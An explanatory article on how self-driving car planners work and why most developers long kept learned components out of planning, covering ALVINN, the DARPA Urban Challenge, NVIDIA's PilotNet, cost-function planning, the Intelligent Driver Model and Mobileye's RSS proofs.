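# Why self-driving car developers kept learned components out of planning, and why many have let them in

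## What does the planner in a self-driving car do?

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches or for a whole trip. The planner is the part of that software that decides where the car will go over the next few seconds. It outputs a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point.

A modular self-driving system splits driving into parts with defined tasks and readable outputs between them. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis that favours a different approach, reports that the vast majority of companies chose this design and had engineers write the planning rules by hand. In the same cars, neural networks often find pedestrians and read traffic lights.

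### One left turn, stage by stage

In a country where traffic keeps to the right, a car turning left on a green light with no arrow must find a gap between oncoming cars, which also have a green light. Engineers call this an unprotected left turn. In Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike*, Nathaniel Fairfield, an engineer at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, called it one of the trickiest things in driving, mainly because it depends on what other people will do. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a catalogue of 21 driving behaviours, gives it the highest safety load. The car must keep clear of oncoming traffic and anyone in the crosswalk, stay stable through the turn, and obey the signal and the right of way.

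Perception comes first. It turns camera images, radar data, measurements from lidar (a sensor that gauges distance with laser pulses), a map and the car's own position into a description of the scene. *Perception component design*, from the documentation of the open-source driving system Autoware, includes in that description the objects around the car, the obstacles it must avoid, the state of each traffic light, and a grid that marks blind spots. At our junction, the description might include a white SUV approaching at 50 km/h, a van behind it, a cyclist near the crosswalk and a blind area behind a waiting lorry.

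Prediction estimates where each of those moving objects will be over the next several seconds. Autoware produces possible paths for each object and gives each path a probability, so it might rate the SUV as much more likely to go straight than to turn. In Apollo, the open-source driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, the planner similarly receives a predicted trajectory for every moving obstacle, according to Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview*.

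The planner gets all of this, plus the route and the car's current motion. Traffic law gives its programmers little help. Peng, Zhu and Lenneman (2022), in *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship*, point out that a rule such as "Yield to oncoming traffic, proceed when safe" does not specify how large a gap to require. Programmers could choose two seconds or five, but at ten, other drivers may find the car too timid. To see what people do, the researchers used a traffic camera in Jackson, Wyoming, to collect more than 5,000 gaps that drivers had accepted or refused. The distance to the oncoming car alone accounted for 89.8% of the decisions, against 83.3% for the time gap, which earlier research had treated as the main factor. The data come from one junction and include no evenings or nights.

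A hand-coded planner has to turn the rule into arithmetic. Autoware's *Intersection* documents one way of doing it:

1. The code calculates when the car would be inside the junction, say from 3 to 6 seconds from now.
2. It widens that period by a margin at each end. With margins of 2 seconds, the period runs from 1 to 8 seconds from now.
3. For each oncoming vehicle, it takes the predicted paths whose probability exceeds a threshold and works out the area that the vehicle would cover in the wider period.
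4. If any such area overlaps the area that the turning car would cover, the code puts a stop line in the car's path.

The code changes the decision to "stop" immediately, but changes it to "go" only after the junction has stayed clear for a set time, which keeps the decision from switching back and forth. If a lorry hides the oncoming lane, the car can stop and then creep forward until its sensors can see the lane. Once the car is too close to stop without braking harshly, the code no longer runs the collision check, because stopping suddenly in the middle of a junction is also dangerous.

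When turning left, the planner should check each vehicle separately. In an annotated left turn, *DriveFoundry* (2026), a work on training data for driving systems, warns that one oncoming car going past does not mean the whole stream is clear. For the same scene, it notes that flashing headlights may be a warning and do not prove that the other driver is giving way.

The planner then issues its trajectory, which according to Autoware's *Planning component design* usually covers 10 seconds in steps of 0.1 second, or about a hundred points. The control stage converts those points into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. Several times a second, the planner reassesses the scene and issues a new trajectory, in a cycle called the planning loop. The plan can therefore change from going to stopping within a moment. Peng and colleagues describe driverless cars in Phoenix and San Francisco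 that had a safe gap, began to turn and then braked hard.

### How a planner can learn

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. It is usually a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers. During training, a program repeatedly measures the difference between the network's output and the desired output, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. The rule that results is hard to work out from the numbers.

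If an engineer used the Jackson recordings to set a minimum distance in the code above, the planner would still be hand-coded, because a person wrote the rule and the data only supplied a value.

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names imitation learning and reinforcement learning as the two most prominent approaches to learned driving. Imitation learning trains a system to copy recorded human driving. Given enough left turns, a network can learn what gaps in traffic local drivers accept without anyone having to specify them. It can also learn their faults. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* warns that naive imitation learning may copy drivers who fail to stop at stop signs. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) adds that a system that copies an expert can perform no better than that expert. Good drivers also rarely get into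 awkward positions, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of them. A small error can carry the car into a situation that the training data barely cover, where larger errors follow. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem through a decade of research.

In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error, usually in simulation. A formula assigns a reward or penalty to the result of each action, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training of this kind. For our left turn, engineers might reward a smooth exit from the junction and penalise a near miss. The planner is no longer limited by the human example, but a badly chosen reward or an unrealistic simulator will teach it the wrong behaviour. *The Era of End-to-End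 Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a common sequence in which the system first learns competent everyday driving by imitation, then uses reinforcement learning to improve on rare and dangerous cases.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a plan with a recording. Suppose the recorded driver let the white SUV pass and turned behind it. A planner that would also have waited for the van scores poorly, even though its choice is safe. But one that would have edged into the SUV's path may differ from the recorded trajectory by only a metre or two, and so score well. No collision occurs in the test, because the recording continues unchanged whatever the planner chooses.

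In a closed-loop test, on a road or in a simulator, the plan moves the car and changes what happens next, so the planner must cope with wherever its earlier decisions have put the car. Guan and colleagues accept that open-loop tests are easy to repeat on a large scale, but stress that they cannot measure recovery from mistakes. Closed-loop simulation can measure it, but it needs more computing power, and the simulated traffic may differ from real traffic.

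Some tests fall in between. The planner's car moves, but the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever it does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares a replay of recorded data to stepping into a video in which the traffic doesn't react to the car, and calls it open-loop simulation. Guan and colleagues classify non-reactive simulation separately. A score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test produced it.

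### Where learning can enter planning

There are four places, and a developer can use any of them without the others:

- A learned component can predict what other road users will do. The hand-written check for the left turn stays as it was, but the paths it compares now come from a network.
- It can score candidate trajectories. Hand-written code might offer three plans (wait, creep forward or go) and a network would rank them.
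- It can propose the candidates and leave it to other software to check them and pick one.
- It can replace the planner altogether, so that the network's own choice of trajectory goes on to control, with or without a final check.

Engineers often draw prediction as a separate stage before planning, so a company can truthfully call its planner hand-coded even when the decision to turn depends on a neural network's forecast. Whether that company had "learning in planning" then depends partly on whether prediction counts as part of planning.

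A single system can also offer several of these arrangements. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* describes a design in which "generators" propose trajectories and a "selector" checks and ranks them. A generator may be hand-written code or a learned planner. In the released version, users can switch on a learned planner, but the hand-coded one remains the default, only one runs at a time, and the release does not yet start the selector.

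### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

People in the industry use "end-to-end" for a way of training and also for a design, and the two are easy to confuse.

End-to-end training adjusts all the parts together, based on errors in the final driving decision. If the planner keeps misjudging cars that are about to turn, the correction passes back through the planner into perception, which may learn to pass on the angle of the cars' front wheels. When perception is trained separately, it gets no such correction. It improves on its own measure, such as how accurately it outlines vehicles, and Guan and colleagues note that such measures may be only weakly related to good planning.

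Single-network driving goes by the same name. In this design, one neural network turns sensor data directly into a trajectory or into steering and speed commands, with no separate perception stage whose output an engineer could inspect.

Even within Waymo, people use "end-to-end" in different senses. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says the term describes a training strategy, and that a system can keep its modules and still be trained that way. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driking* (2026), another Waymo executive, Srikanth Thirumalai, warns of the risks in competitors' growing reliance on single "end-to-end" systems. He is referring to the systems' design, so his warning is compatible with Anguelov's statement.

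| Design | Separate parts with readable outputs? | Trained end to end? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned perception, hand-coded planner | Yes | No | Default setting in Autoware |
| Learned planner added to existing perception | Yes | No | Optional setting in Autoware |
| Learned perception and planner, trained together | Yes | Yes | The system that Waymo describes |
| Single network | No | Yes | PilotNet, a 2016 camera-to-steering network that Guan and colleagues discuss |

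Public debate tends to leave out the type of system in the third row. Such a system still produces a list of objects that engineers can check, although every part of the system is trained using the final driving error.

### With and without a supervising human

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level to the feature engaged at the time, based on the roles the design gives the human and the system, not on how well the software drives.

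Two levels of automation matter most for planners. At Level 2, which SAE calls partial driving automation and is widely known as driver assistance, the human is still the driver. According to a chart in SAE Update (2022), that person must supervise constantly and steer or brake whenever safety requires it. At Level 4, or driverless operation, no human needs to take over, but the car may drive only within permitted conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and weather.

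If a learned planner misjudges the gap in front of the white SUV, an attentive driver in a Level 2 car may brake in time. In a Level 4 car with the same planner, only other software can prevent a crash. Human supervision is an imperfect safeguard. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe Level 2 systems that complete most trips without any intervention, which leaves the driver with little to do except watch, and people with little to do tend to stop watching. Under SAE's definition, a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver.

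A good record at Level 2 is weak evidence about Level 4 because it measures the software and the human together. Waymo calls the step from an improved driver-assistance system to full autonomy a "false summit", and argues that supervising humans may unconsciously smooth over the situations that would expose a fault. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, since some of its rivals are taking this route, but the point about measurement is valid regardless.

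A company that takes the human out therefore needs assurance, which is justified confidence that the system is safe enough, backed by evidence that others can inspect. Developers often present that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe for a stated use. Perception needs assurance as much as planning does, because a network that overlooks a cyclist can kill, as can one that misjudges a gap. Yet for about fifteen years most developers used learned components in perception but relied largely on hand-written code for planning. Some had learned parts in their planning well before the public debate began, so the division was less strict than it looked from outside. Why did most developers treat planning differently, did the evidence support that choice, and why have many since changed it?

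## Who kept learned components out of planning, and for how long?

In 1989, twenty years before Google began the project that became Waymo, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a neural network that had steered a van across part of the Carnegie Mellon University campus. Companies that later wrote their planners by hand therefore had an alternative, although for a long time it could do only a small part of a planner's job.

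### ALVINN and the limits of learned steering

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarse set of laser distance readings, and output one of 45 directions, from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each labelled with the direction that would bring the van to the middle of the road 7 metres ahead. It then steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wood in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace.

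Another group at the university had written conventional image-processing code that drove the same path about as accurately at twice the speed. But that group used a faster computer, and its code had taken many months to develop, whereas ALVINN's training took half an hour.

Pomerleau trained a later version, described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, on a person's driving instead of artificial pictures. The person drove at about 6 km/h for five minutes while the network learned to match the steering. Good driving lacks examples of recovery, so the software made 14 shifted copies of each image, as if the van had drifted to one side, and adjusted the steering for each copy to steer back. The network could then drive the van at its top speed of 32 km/h, more than twice as fast as any other system had driven it.

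Even so, ALVINN was far from a complete planner. It controlled only the steering, so it could not have waited for a gap in oncoming traffic. At a fork it sometimes produced two directions at once, and the van wavered between them. Each type of road needed its own network. Runs lasted up to 800 metres and ended where the road did, or at a difficult intersection. Pomerleau was adding separate "symbolic" modules to plan a route and choose which way to turn, so he expected to leave those decisions to more conventional software. Meanwhile, Ernst Dickmanns's hand-coded system was driving on the German autobahn at up to 97 km/h, though Pomerleau thought it had given up a lot of generality to do so.

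In 1995 Pomerleau abandoned ALVINN. According to the motoring website Jalopnik, a new system, RALPH, matched it on local roads within months. *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering* (Pomerleau and Jochem, 1996) describes RALPH as a sequence of distinct steps: it samples an image, assesses the curve of the road and works out how far the car is from the centre of the lane. RALPH did the steering on a drive of about 4,600 km across the United States. The researchers worked the throttle and brake, as the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!* records.

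The evidence is too thin to treat this change as a rejection of neural networks. Jalopnik reports that the idea behind RALPH was still proprietary, so Pomerleau's technical reason for the change is not public. The university's work on learned driving was also still advancing. *Life in the Fast Lane* (Jochem and Pomerleau, 1996) describes a neural network system that had progressed from following roads to changing lanes and getting through intersections.

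### The planners of the 2007 Urban Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a series of races for driverless vehicles. The last, the 2007 Urban Challenge, shaped the industry. The vehicles drove around a disused army base under California's traffic rules, among one another and cars with human drivers. A team led by Carnegie Mellon won with Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe, and Stanford's Junior came second.

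*Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) explains how Boss chose its path. On an ordinary road, the software placed several target points side by side at a fixed distance ahead and calculated two trajectories to each, one with a gentle start and one with a sharp start. It then used a formula written by engineers to score every trajectory on closeness to obstacles, distance from the centre of the lane, smoothness and a few other measures, and the car followed the one with the best score.

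They had also written the rule for crossing traffic. Boss needed a gap at least as long as

time to cross + delay in the system + 1 second of spacing.

If crossing takes 5 seconds and the delay is half a second, the gap must be 6.5 seconds. For each approaching car, the software added one standard deviation to the measured speed, to allow for measurement error, and divided the car's distance by the result. A car 80 metres away at an adjusted speed of 13 metres per second would arrive in 6.2 seconds, so Boss would wait. From 90 metres away, the same car would arrive in 6.9 seconds, and Boss could go once the gap had stayed open for a full second. The rule took no account of whether the other driver might be about to brake or turn.

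Many of the numbers in the code came from trial and error. Urmson and colleagues allowed 12 metres for a lane change because that worked in experiments. When two cars reached a junction at almost the same moment, the code adjusted their arrival times by half a second to favour the car on the right, again because that value worked well. If something blocked the far side of a junction, Boss waited 15 seconds before looking for another route.

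Junior's planner had a similar structure. It generated trajectories at different distances from the centre of the lane and chose the one with the lowest total score, based mostly on travel time. Its engineers added a time penalty for left turns across traffic, so Junior sometimes made a short detour to avoid such a turn. A set of 13 named states, such as waiting at a stop sign or making a U-turn, determined which rules applied. In a qualifying test, Junior merged into eight-second gaps in two-way traffic.

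Some of the people behind these cars later held senior posts in the industry. Drew Bagnell, who co-wrote the paper on Boss, went to the self-driving truck company Aurora. Dmitri Dolgov, who co-wrote the paper on Junior, *The Stanford Entry in the Urban Challenge* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008), became co-chief executive of Waymo. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) write in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that many key researchers from the DARPA races were leading commercial projects, many of which used ideas from the races.

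Hand-coded planning presumably spread into the industry with these engineers. The race was an easy test of it, though, because DARPA supplied closely spaced waypoints along the route and the human drivers were professionals who drove conservatively.

The Boss team in the Urban Challenge relied mainly on lasers and radar, because it considered direct measurements of distance and speed more useful than camera images, which are richer but harder to interpret. Bojarski and colleagues recall that the type of network now standard in computer vision was "a shunned technology" before the deep learning boom that followed the races. The Urban Challenge therefore doesn't show that engineers trusted neural networks with perception but not with planning. Hand-written planning became a choice that needed explaining only after the boom, when networks had become the normal way to recognise a pedestrian.

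### NVIDIA's steering network

In 2003 DARPA had also funded a six-month research project called DAVE, in which a model car half a metre long learned to steer by copying a person who drove it by remote control. Two of the project's researchers joined the chip company NVIDIA in 2015 and tried the same idea on a full-sized car. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) gives the results for both. DAVE had crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings. The new network, later known as PilotNet, steered a Lincoln on public roads after training on less than 100 hours of human driving.

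The PilotNet team wanted to avoid writing "if, then, else" rules about lane markings, guard rails and other cars. PilotNet took in the image from one camera and produced a steering command 30 times a second. It steered for about 98% of a typical drive in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. The team's simulator counted each human takeover as six seconds. If takeovers on the road were equally short, the driver would have taken over about once every five minutes.

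Like ALVINN, this network did only part of a planner's work. The car's adaptive cruise control set the speed. A safety driver sat ready to take over, and had to at intersections, because the network had no route to follow and could not start a turn. The team wrote in the 2016 paper that they still needed to find ways to verify the network's robustness.

By 2020 the results on main roads were much better. Bojarski and colleagues report an average of about 500 km between takeovers on highways, and one trip of about 1,300 km with a single highway takeover. They used one camera and no lidar, radar or map, so their figures are hard to compare with other companies'. They also left out places where highways split or merge, where a planner has the most to decide.

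The network had also gone from issuing steering commands to producing seven trajectories, for actions such as staying in the lane, moving left or taking an exit. A separate navigation system chose among them. The team made the change partly because trajectories are easier than steering angles to combine with a map or an obstacle detector. In terms of the four places where learning can enter planning, PilotNet had moved from replacing the steering half of the planner to proposing candidates.

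NVIDIA also used PilotNet as an aid to perception. *DRIVE Labs*, an NVIDIA article reposted by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, lists it as one of several networks that each estimated where the car could drive, so that the software could compare their estimates. Bojarski and colleagues called PilotNet a research system and wrote that production systems were far more complex and had backups for safety.

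### Why engineers wanted parts they could inspect

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said in a 2025 talk quoted by Understanding AI that the company had used "an explicit, modular approach because it was so much easier to debug".

In *AI Transparency*, Bagnell (2024) gives the example of a car that fails to move off at a green light. In a modular system, engineers can find out whether the car missed the traffic light, misread its colour, wrongly expected another driver to run a red light, or had all the facts right and still made a bad decision. With a single network, they can only collect more examples, retrain it and hope that the fault has gone.

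NVIDIA's engineers ran into this problem in 2019, and their account is useful because they favoured learned driving. Their network, PilotNet, kept scoring higher in simulation but was becoming less stable on the road. The simulator shifted recorded video to show what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position. It treated the world as flat, so lampposts and other upright objects came out distorted. The network had learned to steer in whichever direction reduced the distortion, which kept it close to the original human driver's path and let it score well without responding properly to the road.

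One clue was that networks trained only to stay in a lane were performing perfect lane changes in the simulator. To confirm the cause, the team drove the same highway twice, once on the left side of the lane and once on the right. A sound network should drive down the middle in both simulations. The faulty ones drifted to the same side as the human driver, often by more than half the human's offset. When the team trained the network on lane centres that people had marked by hand, the effect fell below 5%. Bojarski and colleagues concluded that bugs in neural networks tend to stay hidden, because a network with a mistake in its training will often still appear to work.

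Testing was another reason to keep the parts separate. Bagnell argues that engineers need exponentially less data if they can check each internal prediction separately. If a traffic light has 3 states and the surrounding traffic can take 1,000 forms, checking the two separately takes about 1,003 cases, whereas checking every combination takes 3,000, and each further factor multiplies the number of combinations. But separate checks can miss a fault that appears only when two parts interact, so engineers still need to test the whole car. Dolgov makes a similar case for Waymo in Understanding AI, where he calls a single undivided network "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

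These arguments all support having readable outputs between the parts of a system. They give less support to writing the planner by hand, since a learned planner can use the same readable outputs. But with a learned planner, engineers can't easily answer Bagnell's last question, why the car made a bad decision when it had the facts right. Bagnell concedes that nobody can look arbitrarily far into a learned model, and compares it to a person who can say "I thought the light was red" but cannot explain why.

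NVIDIA's team pointed out from the start that readable outputs also limit the planner, which never receives anything the engineers leave off the list. Dolgov agrees that no fixed set of variables is enough to make a good driver.

Most of these explanations date from 2024 or later, and the people giving them had products to promote. Elluswamy was describing a method that Tesla had already dropped. The 2016 NVIDIA paper's remark about verifying robustness is better evidence of what engineers thought at the time, and it came from people who wanted learned driving to succeed.

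### What developers have said about their own planners

The table sets out what four developers have disclosed about the period before 2023.

| Developer | Source | What it disclosed | Places where learning entered planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (test cars) | Bojarski and colleagues, 2016; Bojarski and colleagues, 2020 | A network steered while cruise control set the speed. Later it offered seven trajectories | Replaced the steering part of the planner, then proposed candidates |
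| Aurora | Bagnell, 2024 | Learned models of behaviour had been in use on the road "for years" | Prediction, and probably scoring |
| Tesla | Elluswamy in Understanding AI, 2025 | An "explicit, modular approach" until about 2023 | Not stated |
| Waymo | Srikanth Thirumalai in Axios, 2026 | Many specialised models in the early days, then fewer and larger ones | Not stated |

Aurora is the clearest exception to the idea that developers kept learned components out of planning. Its software used learned predictions of what other drivers would do. The entry for scoring is an inference from Bagnell's article, which lists inverse reinforcement learning among the methods that research groups were adopting from Aurora's approach. This method uses examples of good driving to work out a formula that scores such driving highly. Bagnell gives no starting date, and Aurora had not yet launched commercially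 when the article appeared, so the article does not show that a driverless service relied on these components before 2023.

Elluswamy's remark about Tesla leaves open whether the planner's predictions came from a network. Thirumalai's two examples of Waymo's early models, one for detecting pedestrians and one for detecting when a light turns green, are both perception models. Waymo's researchers published a learned planner, ChauffeurNet, in 2018, but that isn't evidence that the company's taxis used it. By 2024, Waymo was describing a model that helped generate driving plans (*Behind the Innovation*).

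Outsiders have filled these gaps with guesses. Understanding AI finds it wrong, or at least greatly exaggerated, that Waymo still runs on a clunky collection of hand-written rules, a common belief especially among Tesla's fans. Rivals' descriptions of the industry also need some caution. Alex Kendall, head of the British company Wayve, recalls that its first pitch to investors in 2017 opened with the "classical robotics approach" of splitting driving into parts and largely engineering them by hand. Wayve had a reason to emphasize the contrast, since it was selling a network that would learn the whole task. Its existence also shows that not every developer kept learning out of planning, even in 2017.

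The claim that developers kept learned components out of planning holds up best for cars driven by a single network with no human to take over. Aurora built and tested a single-network system before choosing its current design, which has readable predictions. Waymo also tried the approach and, Thirumalai told Axios, found that "pure end-to-end systems" could not meet its safety bar. NVIDIA's network always had a safety driver, and Tesla's customers had to supervise their cars. Through 2022, none of the four let a single network drive without a human to take over, and Waymo still held in August 2026 that such systems were not safe enough.

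The claim that developers kept learned components out of planning is much weaker for learned prediction and learned scoring. Aurora was an exception, but one company is not enough to establish how common exceptions were. Tesla and Waymo may have used learned components in the same places without saying so in these accounts. The accounts also leave unclear what Cruise, Uber, Mobileye and Zoox had in their planners.

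## How does a hand-coded planner choose a path, and what can be proved about it?

Boss and Junior generated several trajectories, scored them with a formula and followed the best one. Baidu was still building on that design eleven years after the Urban Challenge. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu et al., 2018) describes a planner that ran in dozens of the company's test cars and had driven about 68,000 km by May 2018. The planner's formulas and code are both published, so outsiders can follow one of its decisions from start to finish.

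### From manoeuvre to trajectory

A typical hand-coded planner goes through five steps in each cycle of the planning loop:

1. A state machine, which is a set of named states like Junior's with written rules for switching between them, picks a manoeuvre.
2. The code generates candidate trajectories for that manoeuvre.
3. A cost function gives each candidate a score. It is a formula that adds up penalties, for instance for sharp steering or for passing close to a cyclist.
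4. Hard constraints remove any candidate that breaks a traffic law, leaves the road or needs more braking than the car has.
5. The cheapest survivor goes on to the control stage.

Planners differ in how much they leave to the first step. Baidu's earlier software decided in advance how to treat each nearby object, such as yielding to one car and overtaking another. The 2018 planner finds a rough trajectory first and derives those decisions from it. It does this for every lane the car might use, then compares the lanes.

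To generate candidate routes, the planner places rows of points across the road, covering at least the next 8 seconds or 200 metres, and joins the points in neighbouring rows with smooth curves. Even a small grid, with ten rows of seven points, contains about 282 million routes. The planner uses a method called dynamic programming to avoid scoring them all. It works forward one row at a time and keeps only the best-scoring route to each point, so it scores fewer than 500 curves for this grid. A second calculation then smooths the chosen route.

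The planner chooses a path first and a speed second, although each depends on the other. Fan and colleagues give the example of an oncoming vehicle that enters the car's path when both are travelling at 10 metres per second. They would meet 40 metres ahead, so the planner first plans to move aside there. It then plans to slow the car to 5 metres per second for the pass. But the slower car would meet the other vehicle only 30 metres ahead, so the planner moves the sidestep to that point and no longer needs the car to slow down at 40 metres. This planning takes less than a tenth of a second on average.

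### Scoring a way past a parked van

Suppose that a parked van sticks out 1.2 metres into a wide lane with a solid line on its left. The car can move up to 1.3 metres from the centre of the lane before it crosses the line. An engineer might write this cost function:

cost = 2 × (metres from centre)² + 10 × (metres of clearance short of 1.5) + 1 × (seconds lost)

| Candidate | From centre | Clearance | Time lost | Cost |
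|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass wide at normal speed | 1.2 m | 1.3 m | 0 s | 2.88 + 2 + 0 = 4.88 |
| Pass close and slowly | 0.7 m | 0.8 m | 2 s | 0.98 + 7 + 2 = 9.98 |
| Pass wider still | 1.4 m | 1.5 m | 0 s | 3.92, but crosses the solid line |

The third candidate has the lowest penalty, but the planner rejects it because it breaks a hard constraint, so the car passes wide at normal speed. No saving in time or comfort can outweigh a hard constraint. Baidu's planner treats traffic law this way, but treats its decisions to yield, overtake or edge past something as negotiable.

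The numbers 2, 10 and 1 are weights, and they determine which of the other two candidates the planner chooses. If the engineer raises the first weight from 2 to 10 to keep the car nearer the centre, the wide pass scores 16.4 and the close one 13.9. The planner picks the lower score, so the car now passes the van with 80 centimetres to spare, even though the engineer changed nothing about clearance.

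Baidu's formula for choosing a path has the same structure. It penalises sharp or sudden changes of direction, distance from the centre of the lane, and closeness to obstacles. The obstacle penalty is zero beyond a set distance, grows as the gap shrinks, and becomes very large once the car enters a safety buffer.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

One of the simplest planning rules covers a single task, following the car ahead in the same lane. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced the Intelligent Driver Model to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. Engineers have since adopted it for driver assistance and for controlling self-driving cars, according to Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*. It turns the car's speed v, its gap g to the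 car ahead and the closing speed Δv into an acceleration:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (G/g)²]

G = g₀ + T·v + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

On an empty road, only the first two terms in the bracket matter. The car accelerates at up to a, and accelerates less as it nears its desired speed v₀. The third term brakes the car when the actual gap g is small compared with G, the gap it should have. G is the sum of a standstill gap g₀, a time gap T multiplied by the speed, and an allowance for closing in on a slower car. This allowance depends on the comfortable braking rate b.

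Treiber and colleagues used a desired speed of 120 km/h, a time gap of 1.6 seconds, an acceleration of 0.73 m/s² and comfortable braking of 1.67 m/s². In this example, a car with those values and a standstill gap of 2 metres is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 40 metres behind another. If the car ahead is travelling at the same speed, G is 34 metres and the car behind speeds up slightly, at 0.1 m/s². If the car ahead is travelling at only 15 m/s, G rises to 79 metres and the car behind brakes at 2.2 m/s².

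When comfortable braking would no longer be enough, the formula makes the car brake harder than necessary, which brings the situation back under control. Simulated cars that follow the model therefore do not collide with one another. Zhou and colleagues add the condition that the braking must stay within physical limits. On ice, the formula may call for braking at 6 m/s² when the tyres can deliver only 1. It also includes no response time and covers only the car ahead in one lane. Even so, planners built around this model have competed well with learned ones in simulation.

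### A following distance with a proof

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, proposed a rule that does allow for a slow response. They called their approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They accepted that no car can rule out every collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot avoid being hit if the cars around it close in, and it could rule this out only by staying off the road. They therefore set out to guarantee only that the car would never cause a collision.

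They started from five rules of common sense: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. They then turned these into mathematics. For the first rule, the minimum safe distance behind another car is

d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and u that of the car in front. The car behind takes up to t seconds to respond and may be accelerating at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at B at most.

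Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and braking by the lead car of 8 m/s²:

- Before it responds, the rear car travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
- It then needs 21² / 8, or about 55.1 metres, to stop.
- The lead car stops in 20² / 16, or 25 metres.
- The rear car therefore has to start about 40.4 metres behind.

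That is close to the familiar two-second gap. If the rear car can count on braking at 8 m/s², the distance falls to 12.8 metres, or about 0.6 seconds. If it allows for a lead car that stops instantly, the distance rises to 65.4 metres. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the braking values someone chose. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming harder braking by the lead car covers more of what might happen but makes for very defensive driving. They wanted the values to be set by regulation.

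The calculation compares only where the two cars stop, so the proof must also rule out a collision before then. It assumes that the lead car brakes harder than the rear car. After their speeds become equal, the lead car is therefore the slower one, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. This means the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula covers both.

A second step extends the result from one braking manoeuvre to a whole journey. Whenever the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must brake as described until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula leaves just enough room for this response each time the gap becomes unsafe, so the rear car cannot hit the one in front at any point in the journey.

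Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to check the argument for two cars in one lane. Their proof assumes that the cars start a safe distance apart. They also generated monitors that compare the cars' actual behaviour with the mathematical model while the software runs, to detect when the proof no longer applies.

### What the proof leaves out

Mobileye wrote in *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* (2018) that a car applying RSS to any planner "will never cause an accident". The theorem proves a narrower claim, that the rear car will not hit the lead car if the lead car doesn't brake harder than assumed or roll backwards, and if the rear car measures the gap and speeds correctly and responds as required. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to several lanes and prove that no collisions will occur if every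 car follows the rules.

The claim about causing accidents also depends on what counts as the cause. In RSS, the car that failed to respond properly is responsible, which is one interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, proves that the rule for following another car prevents a collision. The paper offers only an informal argument that a car obeying this rule has behaved responsibly, because the five common-sense rules are too imprecise for a proof.

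The assumptions can fail in ordinary ways. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists overheated brakes, water splashed on a brake disc, ice under only one of the cars, and a lead car that swerves away to reveal a much slower one. For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), it gives safe distances from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each car can brake. The longest is for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip. A planner that always assumed this worst case would leave too large a gap to be useful in good conditions.

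They propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as flat, dry roads or icy hills, and proving safety separately for each. The car must then identify which set it is in, and it may get that wrong. These objections did not come from a rival, since Intel, which then owned Mobileye, paid for the research and employed one of its authors.

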